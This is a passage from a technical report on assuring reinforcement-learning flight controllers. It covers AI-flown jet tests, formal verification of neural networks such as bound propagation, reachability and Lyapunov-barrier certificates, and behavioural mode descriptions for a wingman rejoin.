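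Lockheed Martin and the Air Force don't say in these accounts whether the agent was trained with reinforcement learning or who could take over from it, although the X-62A normally flies with safety pilots. They give a total of 27 without the number of attempts or any distances or errors. Even if no attempt failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in ten.

The VENOM programme has fitted several ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets software fly them. DARPA (2026) announced the first AI-controlled flights in July and says the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. On the first flight, according to Aerospace America, a test pilot took off, handed control to the AI and took it back to land. Developers had trained the agents in thousands of hours of simulation. DARPA has not named those developers, and its announcement does not identify the learning method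 or give any figures for how well the agent controlled the aircraft.

Flight tests on the VENOM aircraft should produce more realistic evidence than DARPA's earlier X-62A flights. DARPA's programme manager told Aerospace America that agents in the X-62A flights received "perfect" information, while those on the VENOM aircraft must use the sensors of an operational F-16. The plan is to start with dogfights and work up to four aircraft against four.

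The uncrewed jets that the US Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft most resemble the wingman, but there is the least evidence about learning for them. General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A for more than four hours with autonomy software from Collins Aerospace. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that a person switched on the autonomous mode from a ground station and sent mission-level commands. Trevithick (2026) reports in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that by September 2026 the production version was flying together with crewed fighters but had not yet begun teaming trials.

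In October, an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a YFQ-44A, a rival design by Anduril, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres. ExecutiveGov's report on the Air Force's announcement gives no measure of how accurately the drone flew and does not describe how anyone could override it. None of these accounts mentions reinforcement learning, and an autonomous aircraft can fly entirely on hand-written rules. These demonstrations are therefore evidence that crewed and uncrewed jets can work together, but not that a learned policy can safely control a jet.

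The Air Force Research Laboratory flew a learned agent on an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, in a three-hour sortie. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes the agent as a product of machine learning and mentions a "multi-layer safety framework" around it.

### Permission to test and permission to operate

Clearance for a test flight applies to particular flights, with a known aircraft, trained crew, restricted airspace and agreed limits. Certification covers every flight that operators may make within the approved conditions, including those long after testing ends. Civil rules also separate the two. The FAA can issue an experimental certificate for research without finding that the aircraft meets the full airworthiness standards, but it attaches operating limits.

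Much of the evidence for a test flight concerns the aircraft and its equipment rather than the policy. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* explains that months of ground tests checked the new equipment and the aircraft's airworthiness before any agent flew a VENOM aircraft. The modified jets then flew in June to check that everything worked safely, and the first agent took control in July. Test teams may also add automatic protection, such as the system that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes on the X-62A.

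A safety pilot can greatly reduce the accident rate during flight tests. Suppose a policy gives a dangerous command once every ten hours, and the pilot corrects 999 of every 1,000 such commands. The accident rate is then one in 10,000 flight hours. Over a 20-hour test programme, the chance of an accident is 0.2%, which the people responsible might accept. For routine use, however, that accident rate is 100,000 times the large-aeroplane limit, and without the pilot the rate is 100 million times the limit.

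The test programme would very probably end without an accident, even though the policy would have given about two dangerous commands. Counting only accidents would miss those commands, so test teams need to record every intervention and work out what would have happened without it. They should also record how long the pilot had to react, which would be only two seconds from 120 metres in the earlier straight-line example.

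## What can formal verification prove?

A policy that completes every simulated rejoin safely will still meet combinations of distance, speed and heading that no test included. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every state in a specified set, rather than testing a sample of flights. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) classify falsification, the search for failures described earlier, as a weaker method because it cannot rule out a violation.

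Researchers who call a policy "verified" may have proved that the network's command is acceptable for every input in some region, or that the policy and vehicle together stay safe over time. The first proof does not guarantee the second. For example, an engineer might prove that the network never opens the throttle when the wingman is within 100 metres of its lead and closing at 10 m/s. A policy that held its speed would pass this check and still cross the 50-metre limit within five seconds.

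Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call these step-wise and multi-step verification. They describe the step-wise tools as more mature, but a safety case for a wingman ultimately needs a multi-step result.

### Bounding a network's output

Most verifiers work best on networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive total and replace a negative one with zero. Two such units are enough to show the method:

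y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

This network computes the absolute value of x, so y always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose y must never exceed 1.5.

A verifier cannot try every x, so it calculates with ranges, a method called bound propagation. If x lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement, because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that both units depend on the same x and can't both output 1.

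The verifier can recover that fact by splitting the inputs into two cases. When x is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero, so y lies between 0 and 1. When x is zero or less, the first unit outputs zero, and y again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. In a larger network, the verifier calculates a range for each case and splits any case whose range includes both acceptable and unacceptable outputs.

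Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, describe a common method that bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a unit's total z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any number from 0 to 1. In the toy network, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is exactly 1, which proves the requirement without any splitting. The bound is still loose in the middle, since it allows y to be 1 when x is 0 and the true output is 0. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

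A unit doesn't have to be split into positive and negative cases if its total keeps the same sign throughout the region. In the worst case, though, every unit doubles the number of cases. The rejoin network has 512 hidden units, which gives 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of positive and negative totals. Most of these cannot occur, because the network has only eight inputs. But the 256 units of the first layer can divide an eight-dimensional space into about 4 × 10¹⁴ pieces, and the second layer divides those further. At a million pieces per second, checking the pieces from the first layer alone would take about 13 years.

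Exact calculation is slow even for far smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on nine networks, each with a single layer of 21 hidden units, that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Finding exactly which inputs lead to a given piece of advice took an average of one hour and 46 minutes per network.

### From ACAS Xu to the rejoin network

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers had compressed its decision rules into neural networks, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of these networks. Reluplex treats the network and the negation of the requirement as one set of constraints and looks for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the requirement holds. Katz and colleagues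 also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) reports that this line of work has verified about 50 safety-related properties of ACAS Xu. One is that the system should not issue an alert when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, which is sensible but concerns only one piece of advice at one moment. The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard benchmark. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, many tools perform similarly on them but differ widely on networks trained by reinforcement learning, so a tool's success on ACAS Xu is a poor guide to how it will perform on the rejoin.

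PREMAP, the program by Zhang and colleagues, takes a command and computes which inputs produce it. It builds an inner set, in which every input provably produces the command, and an outer set, which contains every input that does. Both sets consist of flat-sided pieces called polytopes. For the rejoin network, the command was the first of four rudder options combined with the first of four throttle options.

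The region was a box with a range for each of the eight inputs. The team ran the program for three widths of the range for the wingman's y coordinate:

| Range of the wingman's y coordinate | Pieces in the inner set | Share of the true set covered | Time for the inner set | Time for the outer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 75.1% | 183 s | 19 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 409 | 75.0% | 324 s | 25 s |
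| −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s | 42 s |

The 75% coverage is the target at which the team set the program to stop, not a finding about the controller. The program estimated coverage from random samples because the true set's size was unknown. For the rejoin network, the work increased sharply as the target approached 100%. The outer sets were about 24% larger than the true one. The program has proved nothing about the inputs between the inner and outer sets.

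The box is also small. Its coordinates must have been scaled, since they include negative speeds. If each input can range from −1 to 1, the largest of the three boxes fills about three millionths of the input space.

The choice of command is not a safety requirement, because it does not refer to the distance between the aircraft. If an engineer had already identified a command as dangerous in a given region, PREMAP could help find the flight states that trigger it, which structural coverage cannot do. But even a complete map of all sixteen commands would not include the equations of motion, so an engineer would still have to show where those commands take the aircraft.

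PREMAP can also prove that a property holds in at least a stated share of a region. In one scenario for the vertical-avoidance networks, the other aircraft was below and descending while the network's own aircraft climbed, so the correct advice was that there was no conflict. PREMAP took 5.6 seconds to prove that the network gave this advice in at least 90.8% of the region. That percentage is a share of the region's volume and doesn't account for how often each state occurs in service. The dangerous states for a wingman could fill a millionth of a region and still lie on the path that most rejoins follow.

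Faster methods give up some certainty. In a separate comparison on the rejoin network, Marzari and colleagues report that PREMAP covered 78.7% of the target set in 656 seconds with no error, while the sampling-based method RF-ProVe covered 90.1% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%. An engineer looking for faults to repair might accept that error, but it rules out a claim about every state in the set.

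### Following the closed loop through time

To prove something about a whole flight, a verifier can start with a set of states, calculate a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach one step later, and repeat the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets touches the forbidden region, the closed loop is safe for the number of steps calculated. This method uses the commands the trained policy would actually give, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, described earlier, finds what the best possible control could achieve.

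However, each set usually includes states the aircraft cannot reach. Suppose the wingman is up to 1 metre to either side of its slot, and each second its policy removes half the error. If x is the error and u the correction, then u = x/2 and the next error is x − u. A program that stores only the ranges of x (−1 to 1) and u (−0.5 to 0.5) computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next error. After ten steps, it allows an error of 58 metres when the true error is at most 1 millimetre.

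Straight-line bounds would preserve the link between x and u, and in this example they would give the exact answer. A real policy is not a straight line, so the bounds leave some slack at each step, which carries over into the next. Marzari and colleagues note that results from Everett and colleagues, who use such bounds, become more conservative as the time horizon grows. Dividing the starting states into smaller sets reduces the slack, but the verifier must then follow each set separately.

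In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal and colleagues are unusually frank about three reachability methods that failed on a simplified docking task. In this task, one spacecraft must approach another in two dimensions without exceeding a speed limit.

The team first tried working forwards from the starting states, but could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region. Working backwards from the docking region also failed, because it was hard to find large enough sets of states that provably led there.

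In the third attempt, the team divided positions and velocities into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second. If the arrows formed no loops and no path left the grid, the spacecraft would have to reach its goal. But the team kept finding loops, even with smaller cells, and every cell had a path out of the grid.

Many of these paths do not correspond to any real flight. One state in cell A may reach cell B, and a different state in cell B may reach cell C, so the diagram contains a route from A to C that no spacecraft can follow. The failure therefore shows that the grid was too coarse to prove anything, not that the controller was unsafe. The team abandoned the grid as too complex to refine.

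### Certificates that avoid simulating the whole flight

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state, chosen so that checking single steps proves a property of the whole flight. A Lyapunov function decreases as the vehicle approaches its goal. A barrier function separates the states the vehicle can reach from the unsafe ones, and engineers also use barrier functions in flight to correct a policy's commands. Combining the two functions gives what the docking team calls a reach-while-avoid certificate.

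Let I be the set of starting states, G the goal and U the unsafe states. Let x′ = f(x, π(x)) be the state one step after x under the policy π. A function V that has a lower limit is a certificate if there are constants α > β and ε > 0 such that:

1. V(x) ≤ β for every x in I.
2. V(x) ≥ α for every x in U.
3. V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside G with V(x) ≤ β.

From any starting state, V begins at or below β and falls at every step until the vehicle reaches the goal G. V therefore never rises to α, so the vehicle stays out of U on the way. Because V cannot fall forever, the vehicle eventually reaches G.

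In a one-dimensional rejoin, for example, the wingman is e metres behind its slot, and its policy removes a tenth of that distance in each one-second step, so e′ = 0.9e. The wingman starts up to 60 metres behind, must never be 70 metres behind, and reaches its goal at 5 metres. The certificate uses V = e, β = 60 and α = 70. Outside the goal, e falls by more than 0.5 metres per step, so ε = 0.5 satisfies the third condition. The certificate proves that the wingman reaches its goal within 110 steps, although the wingman needs at most 24.

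These conditions don't guarantee that the vehicle stays in the goal after reaching it, because the third applies only outside the goal. A docked spacecraft doesn't need that guarantee, but a wingman must hold its position, so an engineer would have to add a condition that every state in the goal leads to another state in the goal.

### A verified docking

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports success with certificates on the docking task. The approaching spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms and can thrust with up to 1 newton along each of two axes. Its speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus a small allowance that grows with distance from the target, reaching about 0.22 m/s at 10 metres.

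The team first trained ordinary policies of several sizes and tested each in 4,000 simulations. A network with two layers of 32 units docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs. One with two layers of 64 units docked and obeyed the limit every time, while a larger network obeyed the limit in 92% of runs. Successful docking was therefore weak evidence of safety, and larger networks were not reliably safer.

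For the proof, the team used a policy network with two layers of 20 units and a certificate network with two layers of 30. They trained both networks together and then used Marabou, an extension of Reluplex, to look for states that broke the conditions. Whenever it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and trained again, until Marabou proved that no counterexample remained.

The proofs became feasible partly because the team fixed the certificate's value inside the goal and unsafe regions instead of training the network to learn it, which made condition 2 true automatically. Only one of 25 attempts without this change succeeded within the 12-hour limit. After the change, the method worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, but not up to 4 metres.

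The second change was to compose certificates. The team began with a controller that could dock from a small area around the target, then trained another to start farther out and bring the spacecraft to states the first certificate already covered. A simple supervisor chooses which controller to use. With five controllers, the proof covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis. It took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage.

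This is a closed-loop proof of both safety and arrival for a learned controller, so verification can cover more than single decisions. The task is still much easier than a rejoin. The target spacecraft does not manoeuvre, and the motion has four state variables and no disturbances. The controlled spacecraft is also fully actuated, with a thruster force for each of its two position coordinates. The original benchmark has starting positions up to 150 metres away.

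The proof guarantees arrival but gives no useful deadline. The team required V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, starting from at most 1, and set its value inside the goal to −10. Falling from 1 to −10 at the minimum rate would take 110 million steps. In the earlier simulations, most of the policies docked in 50 to 60 steps on average, but the proof does not guarantee arrival anywhere near that quickly. Such a guarantee would not satisfy the earlier rejoin requirement, which gave the wingman 40 seconds to reach its slot.

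The companion paper shows how much the choice of policy can depend on the proof. Mandal and colleagues tried to prove by k-induction that within k steps either the spacecraft's distance from the target or its speed would decrease. Their original network, with two layers of 256 units, had counterexamples for every k they tested. In one, the spacecraft moved steadily away from the target for many steps before turning back.

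They therefore reduced each layer to 20 units, changed the reward to favour direct approaches, and shortened the starting distance from 150 metres to 5. They also removed the spacecraft's current speed and speed limit from the network's inputs, since these seemed to encourage irregular paths. For the new network, they proved the property in all 71 parts of a region extending 25 metres from the target along each axis, with k no larger than 12. This shows that the spacecraft must eventually start moving closer, but not that it will arrive, which they left to future work.

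Such changes are reasonable for a spacecraft that can push in any direction in its plane. An aircraft may have to turn away from its slot before it can approach safely, so rewarding direct approaches could remove a manoeuvre it needs. A certificate can allow for this if V depends on speed, heading and bank as well as distance, but V is then harder to find and has more variables to check.

### Checking only the critical decisions

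Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) tried to verify a learned collision-avoidance network itself, even though they already had a formally verified fallback controller that could take over before a collision. According to *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021), they were concerned that the two controllers might interfere with each other and prevent progress towards the goal.

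Genin and colleagues describe the test as a two-dimensional game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each chooses its vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft, which can accelerate slightly harder and tries to escape while changing altitude as little as possible. Its network has two hidden layers of 16 units.

The team sorted the states by what the next command could do. In a "safeable" state, every command leaves the aircraft with a guaranteed escape at the next step. In a critical state, only some commands do, and in an unsafe state, none do. The safeable and critical states together serve as the safe set described earlier. If the network chooses an escape-preserving command in every critical state, the aircraft can never move from this set into an unsafe state, so it avoids every collision. Verifying an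 entire encounter therefore requires checking only the network's individual decisions in critical states.

The team divided the states into 23.2 million small cubes, of which 185,000 (0.8%) were critical. A general-purpose solver called Z3 then only had to check the network's command throughout each critical cube.

Z3 proved the network safe in only 21,400 critical cubes, about 12%, and found a counterexample in more than 90% of the rest. Some of these counterexamples may be false alarms, because the team replaced the curved boundaries between safe and unsafe commands with conservative stepped approximations. Kouskoulas and colleagues say the project led to a demonstration of verification for a collision-avoidance network. The demonstration showed how the method works, but it did not prove the network safe.

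In their slides, Genin and colleagues present it as good news that only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios ever entered a critical cube. Entering one doesn't necessarily lead to a collision. But if one encounter in ten depends on decisions that mostly failed the check, the network is far from ready for a task in which a collision would be catastrophic.

The method also needs the safe set, which is practical to calculate for a game with three state variables but not for the ten-variable rejoin. An engineer could use a smaller set, such as the states from which a known turn leads to a safe loiter circle. The proof would remain valid, but the verifier would reject some safe commands. The game also lets the aircraft set its vertical acceleration directly, so it leaves out the delay while a real wingman banks.

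### Limits of size and scope

The field's benchmarks test what its methods do well. The comparison by Marzari and colleagues tests whether sensor noise can change a single decision by a plain ReLU network that chooses from a short list of actions. They found no standard benchmark for multi-step verification, so it is hard to judge whether one closed-loop method handles larger problems than another. They identify scalability as the main obstacle. Some researchers avoid it by verifying a simpler copy of the policy, but must then show that the copy behaves like the original.

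Policies with memory are harder to verify. If a wingman's network stores the lead's recent turns, its command depends on the flight's history as well as the current measurements, so a verifier has to cover every memory the network could have formed. Existing methods often include memories that no real flight could produce, which can cause false alarms. Transformers, which process a history of inputs at once, also contain operations that ReLU-based verifiers handle badly.

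In a formation, proving that each aircraft's policy is safe may not prove that the group is safe, as the earlier example of an aircraft caught between two others shows. Marzari and colleagues note that checking each policy separately is convenient because the checks can run in parallel, but they leave open when these checks are enough to ensure that the whole team is safe.

### A proof about a model

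All these results concern equations that stand in for a vehicle. A sceptic can fairly object that a wingman could have a flawless proof and still hit its lead because of a gust, a late measurement or a rounding error. Part of the answer is to include such effects in the proof. If w is a disturbance and W is the set of disturbances that the engineer allows, the third certificate condition becomes:

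V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ V(x) − ε for every w in W.

For example, suppose a gust w can move the wingman in the one-dimensional rejoin by up to 0.4 metres per step, so that e′ = 0.9e + w. Outside the 5-metre goal, the policy still brings the wingman more than 0.1 metres closer per step, so the wingman must reach the goal whatever the order of the gusts. The engineer only needs to know that no gust exceeds the limit, not how likely each gust is.

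A larger limit weakens what the engineer can prove. If gusts can move the wingman by 1 metre per step, a steady push could hold it about 10 metres behind its slot, and the original claim would be false. The engineer could still prove that the wingman comes within 12 metres of the slot. The docking proof makes no allowance for disturbances. It guarantees only that V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ per step, and even a very small unmodelled push might cancel that drop.

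A proof can account for sensor errors in the same way. If the wingman measures its distance with an error of up to 3 metres, the policy in the example corrects by up to 0.3 metres too much or too little, which uses most of the 0.4-metre allowance. The proof holds as long as the error stays within that 3-metre limit. A proof based on normal sensor errors would not have covered the extreme position estimates that probably misled the small interceptor aircraft described earlier.

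Delay is more troublesome because it changes the equations instead of adding a small error to them. With no delay, a policy can bring the wingman to its slot in one step by correcting its entire distance from the slot. If the same policy acts on measurements one step old, a wingman that starts 60 metres behind its slot reaches it, receives the old measurement and moves another 60 metres forward. If the slot is 60 metres behind the lead, the wingman hits the lead. The proof therefore has to include the previous measurement in the state, which gives the verifier more variables to handle.

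The docking proof also covers the spacecraft's state only at the end of each step, so it can miss a brief violation between steps, as the sampled robustness values did earlier in this report. That matters little at 0.2 m/s, but for a wingman closing at 10 m/s, the engineer would need to bound the motion between steps or require a larger separation at each check.

The network on the aircraft's computer can also differ from the one the engineer verified. A margin in the proof can allow for small changes in the scores. Suppose the verifier proves that, throughout a region, the chosen turn command always scores at least 0.01 more than any other. If the conversion to the onboard computer changes each score by no more than 0.004, the choice stays the same. A margin doesn't protect against software that supplies inputs in the wrong order, so the usual software tests are still necessary. The verifier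 is also a program, and a developer who wants to use its results in place of tests will have to show that it can be trusted.

A proof with stated limits also makes flight tests more informative, because engineers can compare the predicted and actual positions at every step and see how much of the 0.4-metre allowance was used. A single safe rejoin then provides dozens of measurements, rather than just one success towards the billions needed. An error of 0.6 metres would reveal a false assumption even if the aircraft never came close to each other. However, measurements from the same flight are not independent, and tests in calm weather would show little about the strongest gust the wingman may meet in service.

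## Why are higher-level descriptions of behaviour sought?

Pilots describe a rejoin as a series of manoeuvres: the wingman turns towards the lead, closes the gap, slows down and holds its position. A neural network contains no such steps and gives one command for each state. An observer can see manoeuvres only by following a whole flight.

A behavioural description shows the manoeuvres that a lower-level description leaves out. It assigns each moment of a trajectory to one of a small set of modes and gives the conditions for moving from one mode to another. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) defines a mode as a consistent way of handling a particular kind of situation.

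### A rejoin in four modes

Suppose engineers watch many rejoins behind a lead that flies straight at 15 m/s. The wingman can fly at 15 to 25 m/s, turn at up to 13 degrees per second and brake at 1 m/s². Its slot is 60 metres directly behind the lead. The engineers summarise the policy like this:

| Mode | What the wingman does | When the mode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Turn in | Turns towards the slot as hard as it can, at full speed | The slot is within 10 degrees of the nose |
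| Close | Flies at the slot at full speed | 50 metres remain |
| Slow | Brakes fully | The wingman is within 5 metres of the slot and has matched the lead's speed |
| Hold | Makes small corrections | The slot is more than 5 metres away, so the wingman turns in again |

At full speed the wingman closes at 10 m/s and needs 50 metres to match the lead's speed, as in the earlier straight-line example, so it reaches the slot just as the speeds match.

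### The wingman that never arrives

The wingman reaches its slot only if it leaves each of the first three modes. An engineer can therefore ask whether the wingman could stay in any of these modes forever.

Turn in always ends if the lead flies straight. If the wingman kept circling, the slot would move away ahead of it, and the wingman's nose would soon sweep across the slot.

But a lead may also circle while it waits for its wingman. Suppose it turns left at 13 degrees per second in a circle with a radius of 66 metres. The slot then follows a circle around the same centre, with a radius of √(66² + 60²), or about 89 metres. In Turn in, the wingman flies at 25 m/s and turns at the same rate as the lead, so its circle has a radius of 110 metres.

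If the wingman's circle has the same centre as the slot's, the wingman can end up 21 metres outside its slot, with the slot directly to its left. Both go round once every 28 seconds, so the slot stays there. The wingman turns as hard as it can but never points at the slot or gets closer to it. A policy that works from relative positions will give the same command forever, because those positions don't change. This fifth mode, endless circling, occurs because the slot lies inside the wingman's turning circle. A vehicle that could accelerate sideways at will would move straight across the gap.

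The wingman stays about 76 metres from the lead, so it never breaks the 50-metre limit. It fails the earlier requirement to come within 5 metres of the slot in 40 seconds, but only a test with a circling lead would show this.

The engineers can now write a more specific requirement: whenever the lead turns at up to 13 degrees per second, the wingman must leave Turn in within 30 seconds of entering it. In signal temporal logic this is

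G(turn in → F[0, 30] not turn in).

The matching test starts the wingman at full speed, 21 metres outside the slot of a circling lead, and records at least 30 seconds of flight. The engineers can then vary the wingman's starting position and the lead's turn rate and direction. If the wingman fails, they might retrain it to slow down in the turn. At about 20 m/s, its turning circle would be the same size as the slot's.

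### Requirements and unintended behaviour

Some requirements name a manoeuvre, such as the wingman crossing behind the lead. To check one of these, an engineer needs a definition of the manoeuvre that a program can use to recognise it in a recorded flight. Many other requirements need no modes. For example, an engineer can check the 50-metre limit directly from the measured distances.

Using the description as the low-level requirements that training failed to produce would reverse the purpose of a requirement, because the description records the behaviour that training did produce, whether or not anyone wanted it. A policy that crosses ahead of the lead would comply with a description that includes crossing ahead.

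A higher-level description helps an assessor look for unintended behaviour, which structural coverage can't reveal in a network. The assessor can try to trace each mode in the description to a requirement. Endless circling, for example, would stand out because no requirement calls for it.

Remman and Lekkas tried something similar on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car must climb out of a valley. The engine is often too weak for the car to drive straight up, so it may have to back up the opposite hill first to gain speed. They ran a trained policy from 100 starting states and recorded the 64 outputs of the network's last hidden layer at every step. They then compressed these to 13 numbers and used a program to group similar stretches of trajectory.

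Remman and Lekkas paid particular attention to states in which the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal directly. The groups exposed inconsistent choices by the policy, and they improved its performance by using hand-written actions in part of the state space. An assessor would want to find this kind of fault, since a wingman must also choose in some states between closing now and going round again.

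However, the program produced 42 groups for a problem with only two state variables, and people had to work out what each group meant. The program first set aside stretches with few similar neighbours as noise, and Remman and Lekkas then assigned them to the nearest groups. A manoeuvre that occurred once in 100 flights could therefore get the same label as an ordinary one, which would defeat the assessor's purpose.

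### Predicting what the wingman will do next

The pilot of the lead aircraft needs to know what the wingman is about to do. The name of the current mode helps, but the pilot also needs to know what ends that mode. A pilot who sees "Close" and knows that braking starts 50 metres from the slot can tell within a second or two if the wingman is braking late.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* examines the same need in a hypothetical trial, in which a learned agent recommends turns and altitude changes to a controller at the London Area Control Centre. The controller would need to know quickly why the agent recommended that instruction for that aircraft at that moment. A developer would want to see which parts of the reward shaped the decision, and a regulator would want evidence tied to established competency standards. The case study questions whether one form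 of explanation can serve all three, and notes that reading explanations competes with monitoring traffic.

A one-word mode takes very little attention to read, which makes it a good candidate for the kind of explanation EASA wants users to receive. But a misleading mode could be worse than none. If the wingman were circling endlessly, the display would read "Turn in", and the pilot would expect the wingman to straighten up at any moment. The pilot might need a full 28-second circle to realise that something was wrong.

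### Fewer tests and shorter proofs

Modes also let engineers define when a test campaign is complete. The example has four modes and four changes between them. Testing each of these eight with a lead that flies straight, turns left or turns right gives 24 cases. At 1,000 flights per case, the campaign needs 24,000 flights, whereas a grid over the three-dimensional rejoin had 10²⁰ points.

Grouping flights into classes works only if flights in the same class behave alike. Because a tiny change in distance can switch the rejoin network's command, two flights with the same sequence of modes may differ in ways that affect safety. Classes also don't reduce the number of flights needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. To demonstrate a rate below one collision per billion rejoins, testers would still need about three billion collision-free flights for the ordinary rejoins alone. Classes do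 let testers run a thousand tests of a rare situation, such as a circling lead, instead of a handful.

Proofs give a stronger reason to seek higher-level descriptions. Errors in a reachability calculation build up over time, so an engineer may be able to prove facts about each phase, or mode, of a flight even when a proof about the whole flight isn't possible. The engineer defines a set of entry states for each mode, then must prove that a wingman starting in any of those states stays safe and leaves the mode in one of the next mode's entry states.

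For example, the entry set for Slow might contain every state in which the wingman is directly behind its slot, 45 to 50 metres away, and closing at no more than 10 m/s. Braking takes at most 50 metres, so the wingman overshoots the slot by no more than 5 metres and stays at least 55 metres from the lead. The proof for Close must then show that the wingman always enters Slow within those limits. Mandal and colleagues combined five docking controllers in a similar way, but trained a separate controller for each region instead of dividing up a single policy.

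This method would have exposed endless circling, because an engineer could not have proved that the Turn in phase always ends. But the proof for each phase must use the network's actual commands. If the engineer assumes that the wingman brakes fully in the Slow phase because the description includes full braking, the proof shows only that the description is safe.

### Automata of modes

A finite set of modes with conditions for moving between them is a finite automaton. Engineers can write one by hand, as in the example, or have a program extract one from a policy.

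Extraction is particularly attractive for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a finite-state controller whose decisions match the network's as closely as possible on recorded sequences of observations and actions. It does this using either an established algorithm for learning automata or a second network with a specially encoded memory. Verification programs can handle such a controller much more easily than the recurrent network's memory.

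*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses two other methods. One groups memory states that lie close together, and the other gradually pushes the network towards clear-cut transitions during training. Nobody has to label the memory states in advance. But the paper's proofs apply to the extracted machine, and to the network only under additional conditions.

An automaton can also be refined using counterexamples. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), a program proposes an automaton, finds a trajectory that contradicts it and adds the states needed to account for that trajectory. On a small grid, this revealed a square where the routes divide and another where they rejoin. Endless circling would similarly be a counterexample to the four-mode description, and the engineers would have to add a fifth mode.

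### Formulas learned from examples

The temporal-logic formulas described so far were written by hand as requirements, but a program can also learn such formulas from examples.

Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, look for a short formula that separates good policies from bad ones. They tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent often slips sideways and can fall into holes. In one test, ten policies had learned to reach a camp while avoiding holes, and ten had learned only to reach the camp. The program returned

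P>0.76[G(not hole)],

which means that the agent has more than a 76% chance of never entering a hole. All ten good policies satisfy this, and none of the others do.

The formula describes only how the good policies differ from the others, so it leaves out the camp, which both groups had learned to reach. With too few examples, the program could also miss part of the task. When the task was to visit camp A and then camp B, ten examples produced a formula that mentioned only camp B. With larger samples, the formula included camp A but still did not require the agent to visit it first.

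Roy and colleagues' program also needs a complete, finite-state probability model of each policy in its environment, rather than learning from recorded trajectories. Such a model is easy to build for an eight-by-eight grid, but a rejoin has continuous distances and speeds that engineers would first have to divide into cells.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that learns formulas from individual traces, which are sequences of events that a person marks as acceptable or unacceptable. The program keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the answers so far. It then finds a trace that two of these formulas classify differently and has the person mark it. Each answer eliminates at least one formula.

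For a rejoin, two candidates might be

G(slow → F hold) and G(slow → (not close U hold)),

where U means "until". Both require the wingman to reach Hold after it starts to slow, but the second also forbids it to speed up again on the way. They disagree about a flight that goes slow, close, slow, hold, so the program would ask about that flight.

In tests with 36 target formulas, the program always found a correct formula when it compared all the remaining candidates. It started with ten labelled traces and needed on average 6.2 more when it could ask about any sequence of events, and 2.5 more when it could ask only about sequences possible in a given environment. Another program answered in place of the person and never made a mistake. The formulas describe what the person would accept, so learning them is a way to obtain requirements. An engineer would still have to check whether the policy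 satisfies them.

### Guidance laws and phase portraits

Engineers sometimes find that a learned policy behaves much like a guidance law they already know. Proportional navigation, for example, turns an aircraft at a rate proportional to the rotation of its line of sight to the target:

turn rate = N × (rotation rate of the line of sight),

where N is a constant, often between 3 and 5. An engineer can estimate N from recorded flights and measure how far the policy's commands depart from the law. If they agree closely, decades of analysis of the law suggest where the policy should work and where it may fail.

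The resemblance can fail at the aircraft's limits. In the circling example, the line of sight to the slot rotates at 13 degrees per second. With N = 3, the law would require a turn rate of 39 degrees per second, three times what the wingman can achieve. Any result that assumes the aircraft can follow the law would then not apply.

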